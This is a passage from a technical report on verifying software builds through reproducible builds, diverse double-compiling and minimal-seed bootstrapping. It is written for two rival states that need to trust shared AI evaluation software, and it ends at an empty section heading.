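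Keeping the build computer offline didn't reassure him, because Stuxnet and Flame, two malicious programs he counted among governments' weapons, could reach computers with no network connection. He also doubted that anyone could keep a signing key safe from such attackers. His solution was to let anyone build the browser independently, so that a break-in at one computer would show up as a mismatch between builds. People could download the source through Tor, so an attacker would not know whose computer to target. A and B lack this protection because B knows that A will rebuild the software. A can still keep secret which computers it uses.

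Perry (2013), in *Gitian-based Deterministic Build System for TBB (Need MacOS Help!)*, announced matching Tor Browser builds for Linux and Windows on 15 May, three weeks before newspapers published the first documents Edward Snowden leaked about American surveillance. Levsen, van der Waa and kpcyrd (2025), in *a tale of several distros joining forces for a common goal*, credit the leaks for the work on Tor Browser, which the leaks may have helped but can't have started.

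Perry used Gitian, a tool from the Bitcoin developers that builds software inside a standard Ubuntu Linux virtual machine. According to the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two*, the developers first built Tor and its libraries, then Firefox, and then combined them into finished packages. The last step listed the packages' hashes in a text file. Each builder who got the same list could sign it separately, so an attacker who stole one person's key could not forge the other signatures. Users had to check these signatures by hand.

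Perry worked on this full time for over two months, including some nights and weekends. Gitian removed many of the usual differences, such as computer names and build paths, but others remained in Firefox. For example, Firefox's build process signed some libraries with a key that it generated and then discarded, so the developers left those signatures out. In the Windows version, three bytes kept changing for no reason anyone could find. The developers overwrote them and reported that this "seems fine so far". A and B could accept such a fix, because the builder no longer controls those bytes and the file they compare is still the file they run. Their reviewers would probably want to know what the bytes were for.

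Tor's developers have since replaced Gitian with rbm. *Update tool used to build Tor Browser* (Vigier, 2018) dates the change to version 7.5, and *Update rbm for rbm#40084* (Vigier, 2025) shows that Vigier was still updating rbm in June 2025. Comparing builds remained a small, manual job for years. In *Questions about Tor reproducibility*, Vigier (2021) wrote that two team members built each release, compared the results and investigated any mismatch. He wanted more people to build the browser, and the browser to check that several trusted builders had confirmed an update before installing it. But the team was small and busy, and this wasn't a high priority.

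In February 2019 the Tor developers released one test version before a second person had built it. The builder explained in the Tor Project's *Check reproducibility of the build of 8.5a8* that they were running late and the release contained an important security fix. Vigier, writing as boklm (2019), reported that a colleague's build later matched except for one archive of Mac tools. A and B will be tempted to do the same whenever their evaluation software needs an urgent fix. They should agree beforehand that nobody runs a file until a second build has matched it, even if that delays a test.

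Tor's developers now also compare some of their builds with a second organisation's. They use the same build system for Mullvad Browser, which they make with the Swedish company Mullvad. Under the Tor Project's release checklist, they build that browser on a Tor machine or a developer's own computer, request another build from Mullvad's servers, and check that the two match. When Morgan (2025) updated the instructions for Mullvad's build service, the changes also covered the Tor Browser checklists, so Tor Browser builds are probably compared in the same way. An attacker would then have to break into both organisations. Members of the public may rarely check the builds themselves. One developer wrote in the Tor Project's *Document how to verify reproducibility of build of a mullvad/tor browser release* that many users probably don't know that the builds are reproducible or how to repeat them.

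### Debian's twelve years of small fixes

Perry hoped that Linux distributions would follow Tor's example, and wrote that Debian's developers had started to do so after Tor's developers "whispered in a few of the right ears". Debian's contributors held their first brainstorming meeting in 2013. In September 2014 Holger Levsen began building packages twice and comparing the results, first with 100 packages and then with all of them.

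Most of the work since then has consisted of removing timestamps, build paths and similar accidents from one package after another. By May 2026 contributors had fixed 4,347 bugs of this kind, according to Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*. They passed most of the fixes on to the programs' original developers, so other distributions benefit too. Levsen's slides give results for four older Debian releases, and a Reproducible Builds status page from September 2025 adds Debian 13:

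| Release | Reproducible source packages | Share | Built, but with differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 9 (2017) | 23,040 | 93.2% | 1,514 |
| Debian 10 (2019) | 26,653 | 93.9% | 1,405 |
| Debian 11 (2021) | 29,698 | 96.2% | 761 |
| Debian 12 (2023) | 33,240 | 96.9% | 670 |
| Debian 13 (2025) | 36,427 | 96.9% | 829 |

The percentages understate Debian's progress over the last eight years. The number of packages with differences fell by nearly half even though Debian grew by more than half, but it rose again between Debian 12 and 13. Developers could still add unreproducible packages or make existing ones unreproducible, because Debian's policy since 2017 had only been that packages *should* build reproducibly. Levsen had long argued that reaching 100% was a political decision, not a technical one.

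The release team took a large step towards that decision in May 2026, when Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's developers upload new packages to a branch called unstable, and packages that pass certain checks move to the testing branch, which eventually becomes the next release. The team's software now keeps a new package out of testing if Debian's rebuilding service can't reproduce it. It also blocks a new version of an existing package if the version in testing was reproducible and the new one isn't.

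Developers can ask for exceptions to the rule, and packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now. Gevers also mentioned in a later message that the automated comparison leaves out the separate packages of debugging information, which sometimes contain the only clue to why two builds differ. Two days after the rule took effect, Levsen wrote that a fully reproducible release, with 42,000 source packages on eight types of processor, would take "a few more years".

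### Building twice and rebuilding what users install

The table above shows the results of building each package twice in a test system under deliberately different conditions. Gevers calls this a stress test. It finds packages that might cause trouble later, but it can't show that anyone tampered with the packages Debian distributes, because neither build is the one that users install.

Since late 2024 a second service, reproduce.debian.net, has rebuilt the packages that Debian actually ships. It uses the .buildinfo file to repeat the original build and compares the result with the official file. Reproducible Builds (2026) points out in its May report that only this kind of check can reveal a compromised build system.

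Rebuilding a shipped package is easier than the stress test in one way, because nobody deliberately varies the conditions. But it requires the exact old version of every tool, and Debian's archive of old packages only became good enough for this after repairs in July 2024. In February 2025, about three months after reproduce.debian.net started, Levsen and colleagues reported that 96.6% of packages passed the stress test but only 86.0% matched on reproduce.debian.net. The second figure is the share of Debian that outsiders could verify.

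By May 2026 the order had reversed for the testing branch. These are the published rates for ordinary Intel and AMD processors:

| Measurement | Debian 13 | Testing branch |
|---|---|---|
| Two builds in the test system | 96.9% | 75.7% |
| Rebuild of the shipped package | 95.6% | 97.2% |

The 75.7% figure, from the Russian technology news site OpenNET, is much lower than the other three mainly because 21% of the packages in that test failed to build. The test system counts a failed build against the reproducibility rate, even though there are no two files to compare. Only 3% of the packages built with differences, and about 96% of those that did build were reproducible. A fault in the test system probably caused the failures. Reproducible Builds reported that same month that a contributor had fixed a "huge spike in build failures" by adding one missing package to the basic system in which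 the builds ran. The rate for ARM processors was 94.5%, which is close to normal.

Failed builds also explain smaller changes in the stress-test rate. Between September and November 2025, the rate for Debian 13 fell from 96.9% to 96.5%, even though the number of packages with differences fell from 829 to 823. Over the same period, the number of packages that failed to build rose from 252 to 392, according to Reproducible Builds statistics. The later statistics also show a lower rate for the unstable branch than for Debian 13, although 2.2% of packages had differences in both. Developers change unstable every day, so more of its packages are broken at any moment.

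When shipped packages are rebuilt, Debian 13 does slightly worse than testing, most likely because its packages are older and Debian changes a finished release as little as possible. A fix made in 2026 normally goes into testing but not into Debian 13. Security updates for Debian 13 do much worse, at 82.7%. The group is small, and only 15 source packages fail, but these are the updates people install most urgently.

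The stress test can also overstate reproducibility if the test system doesn't build a package the way Debian does. It had been building the GCC compiler and its companion tools without profile-guided optimisation, in which the builder runs a program, measures which parts it uses most and recompiles it to make those parts faster. The measurements can vary between runs, and so can the resulting binary. In May 2026 the contributor who fixed the build failures switched the technique back on to avoid "a false sense of reproducibility". The earlier test results were for a version of the compiler that nobody was using, and the compiler is one of the packages that A and B most need to get right.

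A and B need every package on their own list to match, but they don't need the rest of Debian to. On the system that Levsen used as an example in his talk, 97.35% of the 2,268 installed packages were reproducible. The other 60 were not, and any of them could hide a backdoor. Full reproducibility is much easier on a smaller system. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that every package in one of Debian's basic container images had become reproducible by June 2026. An experimental version of openSUSE, another Linux distribution, has also reached 100%, though with some fixes that aren't ready for general use. The lower part of the evaluation stack could start from something like these, but the AI software that A and B would add on top is a harder problem.

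### Arch Linux, Nix and F-Droid

Volunteers at Arch Linux, a smaller distribution, started rebuilding shipped packages several years before Debian did. They use rebuilderd, a program that checks for new official packages, rebuilds them and compares the results. Debian later adopted it too. In 2020, 86% of Arch's core packages matched, and by early 2025 about 12% of its packages still needed fixing, according to Levsen and colleagues.

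Such a match may not last. In May 2026 someone found that an Arch rebuilder listed the search tool grep as reproducible, but their own build of it came out differently. Grep's build process downloads translations from the internet, and these had presumably changed in the meantime. The same person suggested rebuilding matching packages at growing intervals to catch those that match only briefly. A and B could avoid this problem by disconnecting the computer from the internet during the build and supplying every input as a file with an agreed hash.

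Two recent studies, which share three authors, examine how well builds can be repeated over time. *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, which Reproducible Builds summarised in June 2026, describes rebuilding historical packages from the Nix package system. Nix users describe each package's tools and dependencies completely enough for others to recreate the build environment years later. The researchers could rebuild nearly all the packages, but the results weren't always identical. Malka's earlier study found identical results for 69% of packages from 2017 and about 91% from April 2023, and the new one found up to 93% for 2024. Recording all the inputs was therefore not enough to make builds identical, and the researchers found that dates were still among the common causes of differences.

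Nanni and colleagues found that some app versions that F-Droid, the catalogue of Android apps, had confirmed as reproducible could no longer be reproduced. They tried to rebuild 18,904 of these versions, published between September 2018 and February 2026. Reproducible Builds (2026), in its July report, says that the researchers could build 83% of the versions and that 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the original matches could be repeated. Dependencies that were no longer available caused 76% of the build failures.

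The sample contained only apps that had matched once, so the study doesn't measure how many Android apps are reproducible in general. It is good evidence about decay, though, and decay matters if A and B ever disagree about an old test. Suppose A suspects in 2029 that B cheated in 2027. If the two states have kept only the source code and the hashes, A may be unable to build the software at all. Each state should keep its own copy of every input, including the compiler and the operating system used for the build. Storage is cheap, so relying on the other state's copies or on a public website would be a needless risk.

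### How the record applies to two rivals

An independent rebuild protects people only if someone other than the original builder runs it. In May 2026 Levsen counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch and one for Fedora. He runs the best-known Debian service himself, and he asked his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Hardware costs can't be the obstacle. Levsen (2025) invited people who wanted to set up their own service to a workshop and asked for one or two modern computers with at least 300 gigabytes of disk space between them, and either state could afford hundreds of these.

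Few users see the results of these rebuilds, and fewer act on them. Debian's normal installation tools don't check whether anyone has reproduced a package. A June 2026 demonstration called repro-threshold contacts two rebuilders before each installation and blocks any package that they haven't confirmed with a signed statement. This is close to what Vigier wanted for Tor Browser in 2021, but Debian users have to set it up themselves.

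The rebuilders could also lie, or give different answers to different people. One remedy is a transparency log, a public record that anyone can check and nobody can secretly change. Levsen (2025), in *Reproducible Builds, a very brief summary of the last 12 years*, complained that reproducible builds still lacked such logs, and in May 2026 he listed them as future work. A and B need them less than Debian's users do, because each would rely on its own build. A log would still help them prove to a third country who reported which hash, and when.

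The DevGuard project, which makes security software, comes closer to an arrangement between governments. Its developers build their software on GitHub, which belongs to an American company, and on a German government platform, and compare the hashes. An attacker who controlled only one platform couldn't change the software without causing a mismatch. But the same developers run both builds and want them to match, whereas B might want a build to fail, for instance to delay a test, or might insist that an awkward difference is harmless.

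High reproducibility rates don't measure how well rebuilding catches attackers, because someone still has to pick out the malicious mismatch from the innocent ones. In mid-May 2026, Debian's testing branch had 453 failing packages on Intel and AMD processors alone, according to figures that Sibaud (2026) posted in a comment on *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*. Finding out why even one package differs can be difficult. The condor package gave inconsistent results until a contributor followed a hunch and discovered that its build copied the version of the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, into the file. Levsen remarks in his list of causes that backdoors might be among them.

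A and B could do much better than this if they start with no mismatches. A single new difference would then stand out, and both states would have experts ready to investigate it. They would also have more motive to investigate than most volunteers, who rarely have reason to suspect each other.

Even a perfect record of matches wouldn't rule out a trusting-trust attack, because Debian's rebuilders all install the compiler binary that Debian used. Perry's readers asked about this in 2013, when Tor still relied on Mac compiler binaries from a single outside developer. He planned to build the compilers from source as well, then produce identical copies of the browser on several Linux distributions, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every distribution. He looked to diverse double-compiling to remove the threat entirely.

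## Diverse double-compiling as a test for a corrupted compiler

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) can expose a corrupted compiler even if everyone who rebuilds a program has used that compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and checks whether the output is identical to the suspect binary. The programmer Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a mailing-list message in 1998. Wheeler later named it, worked out when it is valid and published the first demonstration.

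### The procedure

Suppose A and B want to build their evaluation software with a compiler whose binary is X. According to its supplier, an earlier compiler, P, made X from the source sX. P is X's parent, and it has a source of its own, sP. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, that can compile sP. If c(s, K) means the binary that compiler K makes from source s, the procedure is:

1. Stage 1 = c(sP, T)
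2. Stage 2 = c(sX, stage 1)
3. Compare stage 2 with X, bit for bit

The tester compiles the parent's source with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source. If the final file is identical to X, then X contains exactly what its source describes, provided certain premises hold.

Two different compilers normally produce different binaries from the same source, because each has its own way of choosing machine instructions. Wheeler has had to explain repeatedly that diverse double-compiling doesn't require these binaries to be identical. Stage 1 therefore differs from both P and X, and may even run on a different type of processor. But a program's output shouldn't depend on which compiler translated it. If two correct C compilers translate a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, the binaries will differ, but both will print 4. The same applies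 to a compiler, which is a program whose output is a binary. Stage 1 and P come from the same source, so they should give the same output for the same input. Since P turned sX into X, stage 1 should too.

Suppose X contains a trusting-trust attack. Neither X nor P runs during the test, so any hidden code in them can't copy itself into stage 2. If someone applied DDC to Thompson's corrupted compiler with an uncorrupted second compiler, stage 2 should be the shorter, clean file, which wouldn't match the corrupted one.

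Wheeler recommends that testers first repeat the supposed original build with P, as a control, and see whether they get X. If they don't, they are missing some tool or setting, and DDC will fail too. X may still be corrupt even if they do get it, because a corrupted compiler can also reproduce itself.

Often sP and sX are the same, because developers compile a new version with the old compiler and then recompile it with itself so that it benefits from its own latest optimisations. A and B should prefer a compiler made this way, because they have to review both sources and would then have only one to read. If sP openly contains code that adds a backdoor to the next version, stage 1 will add the backdoor as well, and X will match. Wheeler (2010) calls this a "pop-up" attack in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a reposted conference paper from 2005, because the malicious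 code appears in the source of one version and is gone from the next.

Even if A trusts T, using it for everything would make A depend entirely on T, which may be slow or lack features that A needs. DDC uses T only to check X, so an attacker has to corrupt both.

### The proof and its premises

Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives three formal proofs. The program Prover9 found the proofs, a second program checked every step, and a third showed that the premises don't contradict each other.

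The main proof is short. A binary here "fits" its source if it does everything the source describes and nothing else. If T translates sP accurately, stage 1 fits sP. If sP also describes a compiler that translates sX accurately, stage 1 translates sX accurately, so stage 2 fits sX. If X is identical to stage 2, X fits sX too.

That would be of little use if honest compilers failed the test, so another proof shows that they pass under normal conditions. It assumes that P fits its source, and the remaining proof derives this from facts about the "grandparent", the compiler that made P. Altogether there are twelve premises, some of which are just definitions:

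| Premise | Needed to show that a match means X fits its source | Needed to show that an honest X will match | Needed to show that P fits its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T translates sP accurately | Yes | Yes | |
| sP describes a compiler that translates sX accurately | Yes | | |
| Stage 1 is what T makes from sP | Yes | Yes | |
| Stage 2 is what stage 1 makes from sX | Yes | Yes | |
| An accurate translation gives a binary that fits its source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
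| X is what P makes from sX | | Yes | |
| P fits sP | | Yes | |
| The compiler that sP describes is deterministic and portable when it compiles sX | | Yes | |
| Binaries that fit the same deterministic and portable source give the same output for the same input | | Yes | |
| Compiling means running the compiler on the source, with adjustments for the target computer, and keeping only the binary | | Yes | |
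| P is what the grandparent makes from sP | | | Yes |
| The grandparent translates sP accurately | | | Yes |

The tester must also have genuine copies of X and both sources, and an uncorrupted program to compare the files. A should use a separate computer to copy X from the disk, because a corrupted system could return a clean file instead.

A non-deterministic compiler may fail the test even if nobody has tampered with it, but non-determinism can't make a match misleading. The compiler that sP describes must produce the same output every time it compiles sX, though it may use random numbers or parallel tasks internally if they don't affect that output. It doesn't have to be deterministic when it compiles other programs, and T doesn't have to be deterministic at all.

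Portability means the output is also the same on all the computers involved, so the parent's source can't rely on anything its language doesn't specify. For example, C guarantees only that an ordinary integer can hold 16-bit values. A program that reads 2,147,483,648 and adds one may give different answers depending on the compiler.

The premise about T requires only that it translate one program, sP, accurately on the computer where the tester runs it. T can be slow and full of bugs. It can even contain hidden code that attacks other programs, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. But it must treat every construct in sP as sP's developers intended, including any non-standard language extensions. If it can't, the tester may adapt the source first, but then has to trust the adaptation as well.

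No proof shows that a particular T meets this premise. Wheeler therefore describes a pass as "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one". Testers can strengthen it by choosing T well and repeating the test with other compilers.

### Wheeler's demonstrations

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, the Tiny C Compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. He had built the tcc binary himself and had good reason to think it was clean, so it should have matched stage 2. It didn't, and he eventually traced the mismatch to two faults in tcc.

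One was a bug in how tcc handled small numbers. Intel-type processors can store a small number inside an instruction in one byte instead of four, and tcc is meant to use the short form. But a copy of tcc compiled by tcc itself sometimes failed to detect that a number was small enough, and wrote six-byte instructions where a copy compiled by GCC wrote three-byte ones. The instructions did the same thing, but the files differed. Wheeler tracked the bug down himself before discovering that it was already on tcc's list of known defects.

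The other fault was that tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces and never set the last two bytes, which kept whatever was already in memory. Those bytes did not affect how the program ran, but they made the comparison fail. Once Wheeler had worked around both faults, the files were identical.

This tested the method more than it tested tcc. GCC had also built the first tcc binary in the chain that led to the suspect binary, so the test might have missed a backdoor that came from GCC.

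To see whether DDC catches an actual attack, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk. One was clean, and the other contained a trusting-trust attack on a login program. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. With GNU Clisp, a standard Lisp system, as the second compiler, only the clean binary matched stage 2. The differences between the corrupted binary and stage 2 showed that the corrupted compiler was checking for the login program and inserting special code into it.

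The largest test was on GCC's C compiler. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, had tried for a long time to apply DDC to the GCC binaries that the Linux distribution Fedora shipped. They failed because Fedora hadn't recorded everything they needed to repeat its builds. So Wheeler built his own binary of GCC 3.0.4 and tested it, using Intel's compiler icc as T. He chose an old version partly because icc couldn't easily compile GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 or 4.1.2.

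Again the files differed at first. GCC stores the path of its build folder in the binary, so both builds had to use the same folder. The other cause took much longer to find. The build process copied one library, libiberty, from the previous stage, although according to GCC's documentation it recompiled the whole compiler at each stage. The finished binary therefore contained code generated by two different compilers. After Wheeler forced a full rebuild, DDC reproduced the suspect binary exactly.

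The GCC test shows that DDC works on a large compiler, but Wheeler ran it only on a binary he had built for the purpose. He also left out the assembler, linker, C library and operating system, any of which could contain hidden code. Testers who have the source can cover these by treating them as part of X, but he didn't attempt this.

### Later uses

Few people seem to have run DDC since Wheeler's own tests. The clearest case he reports is GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a starting point for building other software from source. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical results each time. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on a binary by anyone else, but he thinks it adds only limited confidence because three of the tests used GCC and the distributions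 share much of their other software.

In 2020 a Guix developer wanted to test tcc with Clang, the main open-source alternative to GCC, as the second compiler. The developer had found a single command for stage 1 but didn't know how to use its output for stage 2. Courtès (2020) replied in *Diverse Double-Compiling, --with-c-toolchain and trusting trust* that this would probably require writing code to describe the chain of builds. Writing that code is a small obstacle for a programmer, but the need for it suggests that DDC was still far from routine.

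Students have also worked on DDC. Christensen's *Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment* describes a master's project on running DDC in an automated build system. Automation would suit A and B, who would have to repeat the test whenever they update the compiler. Skrimstad's thesis at the University of Oslo considers DDC with more than two grandparent compilers. Wheeler also lists a 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz, which implements a trusting-trust attack on cryptocurrency software and uses DDC to defend against it.

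A and B should expect a good deal of new work. Wheeler's GCC run dates from 2009 and used a version that was already old. GCC's developers have since moved its source from C to C++, a much larger language, so fewer compilers can serve as T. But the tools and records from the reproducible-builds movement should make mismatches easier to trace, and Wheeler writes that he wishes he'd had one of those tools, diffoscope.

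### Two states, each with its own second compiler

Suppose B supplied X, a GCC binary. A and B first exchange hashes of X, both sources and the build instructions, so that neither can change them later. Only then does each pick a second compiler, without telling the other. This order keeps B from preparing for A's choice. Each state runs the test on its own isolated computers. With invented hashes, the results might look like this:

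| File | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| X | `9d40` | `9d40` |
| Stage 1 | `31fa` | `c87b` |
| Stage 2 | `9d40` | `9d40` |

The stage 1 files differ because A and B used different second compilers. As long as A's compiler translated sP accurately, A can conclude from its own result that X corresponds to its source, without trusting B's compiler or report. B can draw the same conclusion from its own test.

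B's reported match adds almost nothing to A's confidence. Both states know the hash of X beforehand, so B could have reported `9d40` without running anything. The two reports would be more useful to a third country, which could be misled only if both states were wrong or dishonest.

Suppose A's stage 2 has the hash `5e12` instead. Since an honest compiler must match when all the premises hold, at least one premise is false, but the mismatch doesn't show which one. Someone may have corrupted X or planted hidden code in A's second compiler. A compiler may have a bug, as tcc did, or its output may depend on chance or on unset bytes. A may also have used a different folder or library from the original build. Every mismatch that Wheeler traced in an honest compiler had an innocent cause, so A shouldn't treat one as proof that B cheated.

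To narrow down the cause, A can run stage 2 again. If that gives yet another hash, the compiler is non-deterministic. If the hash stays at `5e12`, A can repeat the whole test with an unrelated second compiler. If that also leads to `5e12`, the fault probably isn't in either second compiler, and A should examine X and the record of how it was made. The cause may still be a bug in the parent, so someone has to work out what the differing bytes do. In tcc they made some instructions longer, while in the corrupted Lisp compiler they were code that attacked a login program.

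Before they settle the cause, the two states can set X aside and compare their stage 2 files with each other. If these match, A and B can use that file instead, since each made it from the reviewed source, starting with a compiler it chose itself. They should still find out what was wrong with X, because it may have built other software they rely on.

If B reports a mismatch and says it used a secret compiler, A can't check whether B is only trying to cause delay. The agreement could therefore let both states use secret compilers, but require a state that reports a mismatch to reproduce it with a compiler the other side can run.

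### Choosing a compiler that B hasn't corrupted

B could try to plant the same hidden code in both X and T. Even if the two compilers are very different, Thompson's method of changing the source text as the compiler reads it makes it fairly easy to get the same corrupted file from both, bit for bit. When sP and sX are the same, T only has to add the attack's source text to sP. Stage 1 is then a corrupted compiler that adds the same text to sX, so stage 2 is identical to the corrupted X.

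This is difficult because B has to get its hidden code into whichever compiler A picks, and A can use several. Wheeler (2009) notes in the slides for his doctoral defence, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, that the attacker must corrupt all of them, whereas the defender needs only one that is sound. Suppose ten unrelated compilers could do the job, B has corrupted five, and A picks three at random. The chance that all three are corrupted is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or about 8%. If two of the three lead to a match and the third doesn't, A should investigate rather than take a majority vote, because the third may be the only uncorrupted one.

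The assumption of ten unrelated compilers is probably optimistic, since many compilers share ancestors. Wheeler argued that icc was unlikely to contain much of GCC's code, because copying it would have violated GCC's licence. But Intel has since replaced icc with a compiler based on LLVM, which Clang also uses, so a tester who used both would be running largely the same program twice. Ancestry can also matter when two compilers share no source code. If a corrupted GCC compiled an early version of T, it could have planted code in T that still detects GCC. Wheeler thinks this would be hard, since the attacker would need to know about T very early in its development. Ideally, though, no version of X or its parent should ever have compiled T.

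A can reduce the risk by using a compiler much older than X, because whoever wrote it could hardly have prepared for source code that didn't exist yet. This works only if A is sure of the copy's age. A disc that has been in a cupboard since the 1990s is good evidence of that, but B could have altered an old version downloaded from the internet. A compiler that old probably can't compile current GCC source directly, but A can use it to build a more capable compiler to serve as T. A can also rename variables and reorder statements in sP where this doesn't change its meaning, so that hidden code triggered by particular text doesn't run.

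The most secure choice might be a compiler that A writes itself and never shows to anyone. It needs to compile only one program, and it doesn't matter if it is slow. Writing a compiler that can handle a C++ program the size of GCC would be a lot of work, but a state could do it.

Some languages have only one complete compiler. Rust is close to this, since nearly everyone uses rustc. A reader commenting on LWN's *Compiling Rust with GCC* (2022) proposed mrustc as the second compiler. It lacks many features, including checking Rust's memory-safety rules, so it can't replace rustc for programmers, but DDC only requires the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source correctly. Where no such compiler exists, testers can use an older version of the suspect compiler, though this test is much weaker because the older version may contain the same attack. Neither method works on NVIDIA's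 closed compiler unless NVIDIA provides the source.

Another worry is that independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment. Wheeler replies that their finding concerns accidental errors. Two compilers might share a bug, which DDC could miss, but two programmers won't both write a self-copying backdoor by accident. The finding matters if A relies on DDC to show that the compiler is correct, but DDC isn't meant for that.

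Both tests could also run on processors with the same hidden flaw. A can guard against this by running stage 1 on another type of processor, since neither T nor stage 1 has to run on the kind of machine that X is for. A could also use an emulator, a program that imitates a different processor, and preferably one that it wrote for this test. These measures protect the test, but not the computer on which A and B later use the compiler. To apply DDC to the chip itself, they would need a way to check that two chips are identical, which is much harder than comparing two files. Wheeler cites research in which a malicious change to a chip required as little as one added gate. Gates are tiny switching circuits, and a modern processor has many millions of them.

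T is itself a binary that somebody made. A could apply DDC to T, but would need another compiler to do it, and then another to check that one. Wheeler accepts that the chain must either end with a compiler the tester trusts for some other reason or loop back to one already in use.

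## Building a compiler from a seed small enough to read

Bootstrapping lets A end this chain without trusting somebody else's compiler. A starts from a program of a few hundred bytes, which a specialist can check by hand, and builds everything else from source, including the compiler.

### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

A bootstrap seed is the pre-made binary or binaries that a toolchain starts from. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, an announcement from the Linux distribution GNU Guix, defines software as bootstrappable if it doesn't depend on a binary seed that nobody can build from source.

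A build can be reproducible without being bootstrappable. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (Courant, Lepiller and Scherer, 2022) points out that people usually reproduce a build by copying the original builder's environment, including the compiler. If that compiler is corrupt, the process "just reproducibly builds a malicious binary" (*Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix*, 2022). A program built entirely from source may still not be reproducible, for example because it contains a build timestamp. A and B therefore need builds that are both reproducible and bootstrappable.

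Most seeds are far too large to read. According to the GNU Guix manual, the binaries that Guix traditionally started from came to about 250 MB and were nearly impossible to audit. NixOS, another Linux distribution, starts from about twenty prebuilt programs. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that a self-copying attack can start from one of these programs other than the compiler. A smaller seed leaves fewer places to hide such an attack, which diverse double-compiling misses if the testers vary only the compiler.

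Compiler authors often use "bootstrapping" to mean building each version of a compiler with an older binary of the same compiler, which is nearly the opposite of starting from a small seed. Both bugs and backdoors can survive this process. Courant and colleagues had heard of two such bugs, one in a version of the language Scheme and one in an early version of Caml.

### From a few hundred bytes to GCC

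Guix's chain starts with a program called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F) from a text file and writes each pair as one byte. A line of its source looks like this:

`39D3 ; cmp_ebx,edx # Check if we are done`

The program uses only the first four characters, which stand for the two bytes of a machine instruction that compares two numbers. The rest of the line is explanation for readers. Because every byte of the binary appears in the commented text, the GNU Guix manual describes the seed itself as source code.

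The seed's size depends on the version. In 2023, Guix announced a 357-byte seed for ordinary Intel and AMD processors. The description of stage0-posix, the collection of programs that covers the first stages, lists 256 bytes. In GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024), a developer gave the size as 190 to 192 bytes. Even the largest, written as 714 hexadecimal digits, fits on one page.

A can check the seed without using hex0, by converting the commented source into a binary with a one-line command that uses standard text tools, then comparing the result with the seed. Faase, in *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, describes doing the conversion in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward programming language with only eight commands, and getting an identical file. Someone still has to read the instructions and confirm that they do nothing besides this conversion, but the program is short enough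 to make that manageable.

Each later program is easier to write than the one before. In hex0, the programmer has to count the bytes a jump skips and type the number, as in `74 14`, which jumps ahead 20 bytes if two numbers are equal. Two languages later, in hex2, the programmer can name the destination and let the computer count the bytes. In the next language, M0, the instruction has a name too, and the line becomes `je %loop_options_done`.

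The most complete public chain comes from live-bootstrap (2020), a volunteer project that tries to build a working Linux system using only source code that people can audit. live-bootstrap's *parts.rst* describes every step. These are the main ones:

| Program | Language of its source | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal digits | Turns digits into bytes |
| hex1, hex2 | hex0, then hex1 | Calculate jump distances from labels |
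| M0 | hex2 | Allows names for instructions |
| cc_x86 | M0 | Compiles a small part of C |
| M2-Planet | That part of C | Compiles a larger part of C |
| GNU Mes | Simple C and Scheme | Runs a C compiler written in Scheme |
| TinyCC | C | Compiles most of standard C |
| GCC 4.0.4 and 4.7.4 | C | Compile full C and, from 4.7.4, C++ |
| GCC 10.4 and 13.1 | C++ | Compile current software |

GNU Mes connects the hand-made tools at the bottom to ordinary software. Its interpreter for Scheme, a small programming language, is about 5,000 lines of C simple enough for M2-Planet to compile. The interpreter runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme, which then compiles a version of TinyCC with 27 patches. Wheeler used TinyCC, also called tcc, in his first test of diverse double-compiling. Here, TinyCC has to recompile itself three times to gain features such as support for fractional numbers.

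TinyCC can't compile a current GCC, because GCC has needed a C++ compiler since version 4.8, released in 2013. live-bootstrap therefore goes through GCC 4.7.4, the last version written in C. Guix takes a slightly different route, through GCC 2.95.3. Much of the remaining work goes into supporting tools. live-bootstrap has to build a shell, text-processing programs and five successive versions of Perl before it can build its first GCC.

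The document lists about 170 steps, although some only create folders or delete old files. In GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2021), a developer said the whole process took close to two hours on a laptop, and longer in an emulator. It has probably become slower since then. According to GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2023), one part had been running for 2 hours and 12 minutes on GitHub's servers in December 2023 and wasn't finished. Either state could run the whole process every day.

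The chain can also be reproducible. In the same month, someone built live-bootstrap twice from fresh copies and got the same hash. Two builds by one person are weak evidence that A's and B's builds would match, but tracing a mismatch should be fairly easy. Early in the chain, live-bootstrap builds a hashing program and uses it to check the binaries it produces. A and B could compare their lists of hashes and look for the first step where they differ.

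### What A still has to trust

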